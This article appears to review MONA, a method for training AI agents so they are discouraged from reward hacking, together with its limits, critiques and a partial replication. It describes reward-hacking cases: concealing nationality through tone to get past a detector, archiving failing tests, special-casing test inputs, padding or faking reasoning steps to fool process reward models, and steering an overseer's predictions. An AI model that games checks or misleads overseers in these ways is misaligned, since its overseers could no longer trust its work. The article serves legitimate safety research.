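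The detector penalty doesn't seem to have taught the model to evade detection here, although such penalties can. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

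Splitting a policy into a planner and executors depends much more on detection than MONA does. In the earlier example of archiving the failing parser test, the written subgoals could help a monitor notice that the test no longer runs, but something still has to notice it. Under MONA, the later reward for passing the tests doesn't count towards the archiving. Archiving earns only the approval an overseer would give to tidying up, which should be less than the approval for work on the faulty parser.

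However, MONA doesn't reveal whether a hack took place, whereas a planner leaves subgoals that someone can inspect. Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding is closer to MONA than a planner is, because a sub-manager gets no reward for what its work later makes possible. But the top manager still learns from the whole outcome, so it could learn to assign the steps of a hack.

### When the set-up looks as good as honest work

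In a podcast interview with David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are also correct. If they earn the same score as thorough tests, MONA doesn't discourage them, and the result depends on which kind the model tends to write.

Lindner accepted this for a score that measures only correctness. He thinks the model that scored the tests also gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never tried scoring correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without that effect. Lindner expects honest steps to score somewhat higher in practice, because the steps that prepare a hack usually look strange to a person.

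Approving each step does not guarantee that an agent won't learn a harmful hack. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that each step towards such a hack might look best to the overseer. They add that an agent could acquire its own goals and commit to a long plan, even though training gave it no incentive to.

### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA can't discourage a hack that needs no preparation. In the test-driven environment, the model sometimes special-cased every test input. Farquhar and colleagues prevented this with a penalty of 0.002 per character. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.8, which is most of the reward for passing the tests.

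The designer has some choice over what counts as one step. If each command is a step, deleting a failing test and running the remaining tests are separate steps, so the deletion gets no credit when those tests pass. If a step is a whole turn, the agent can do both in one step and collect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend shrinking steps until the overseer can evaluate each one accurately.

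Models that choose where their own steps begin and end can exploit that freedom. This has happened with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that one policy learned to give empty or nonsensical answers, which scored well. When the researchers changed the reward model, those answers disappeared, but the policy began to put its whole solution in a single long step.

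*ScalePRM* (2025) describes the opposite trick, in which models broke simple operations into many correct sub-steps to raise their average score per step, which determined part of the reward. An overseer who scored each step's usefulness, as MONA intends, would have a reason to mark down this padding, unlike one who scored only correctness.

### Steps that only look sound

Scoring steps also fails if the scorer gives high scores to fluent writing with bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. The only reward came from process reward models. Their scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct.

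One reward model, Skywork, led the policy to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With another, from the Qwen family, the policy wrote so little that it avoided making errors. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style. A model this small could probably solve few AIME problems anyway, so the low accuracy doesn't show that training made it worse. More importantly, the reward models gave nearly perfect scores even though almost all the solutions were wrong.

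Both reward models had seemed robust to changes of style before training. Rewording or lengthening a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1. But the Qwen reward model mostly kept its high scores when solutions were paired with unrelated questions. Skywork scored these mismatched pairs much lower, but it penalised false assumptions inserted into the reasoning less consistently.

These experiments didn't use MONA, but a myopic agent would have much the same incentive to write steps that look sound. The deception happens entirely within one step, so ignoring later rewards doesn't prevent it.

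### Errors in the approval

An overseer who looks ahead can also be wrong about where a plan leads. Filan describes an objection by Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book one paragraph at a time. A reader predicts how the book will continue and approves of the opening, without realising that it leads towards propaganda. Myopic training would then reinforce the first step of a harmful plan, because the reader's prediction has replaced the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agent has an incentive to make an overseer expect good results.

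Letting the overseer see what actually happens can restore the original incentive. In one version of the loan experiment, approval for a summary was calculated by giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the resulting decision. The MONA agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because doing so now directly raised its approval.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of forming the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

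| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Depends on the overseer's judgement |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and reward it |
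| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the overseer's prediction of how useful each action would be. The ranking as a whole is supported mostly by argument, and the researchers left it to others to test in realistic settings.

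### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less training reward, because it doesn't optimise the total. That is an advantage when the extra reward would come from hacking, but the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

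Despite this loss, the agent can do more than imitate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward on average as an expert if the approval equals the future reward the expert would earn. However, this result concerns the reward as specified, and a real overseer can only estimate that reward.

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself, which would make the agent unnecessary. Someone pointed out in reply that MONA improved true performance during training in both language-model environments. That supports MONA, but in the programming environment the researchers had told the agent to program badly, to leave room for improvement. They had not given that instruction to the model that scored the agent's tests. Comparing the agent directly with the overseer on the same task would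 be more convincing.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice seems less sound after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which went ahead despite an early alert.

### A partial replication

Farquhar and colleagues published their results at ICML in 2025, but they appear to have had little independent testing since. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reran a simple version of the camera experiment that doesn't use a neural network. For the neural-network version, he confirmed the main result from the original team's released data instead of repeating the full training. He then replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples.

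| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has little chance to hack it. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might restore the intended behaviour or bring back the hacking.

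His learned approval also departs from the original idea. One classifier predicts whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another predicts whether it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the difference between the two. The second classifier was trained on this particular hack, so the experiment can't show whether learned approval would prevent a hack that nobody had recognised.
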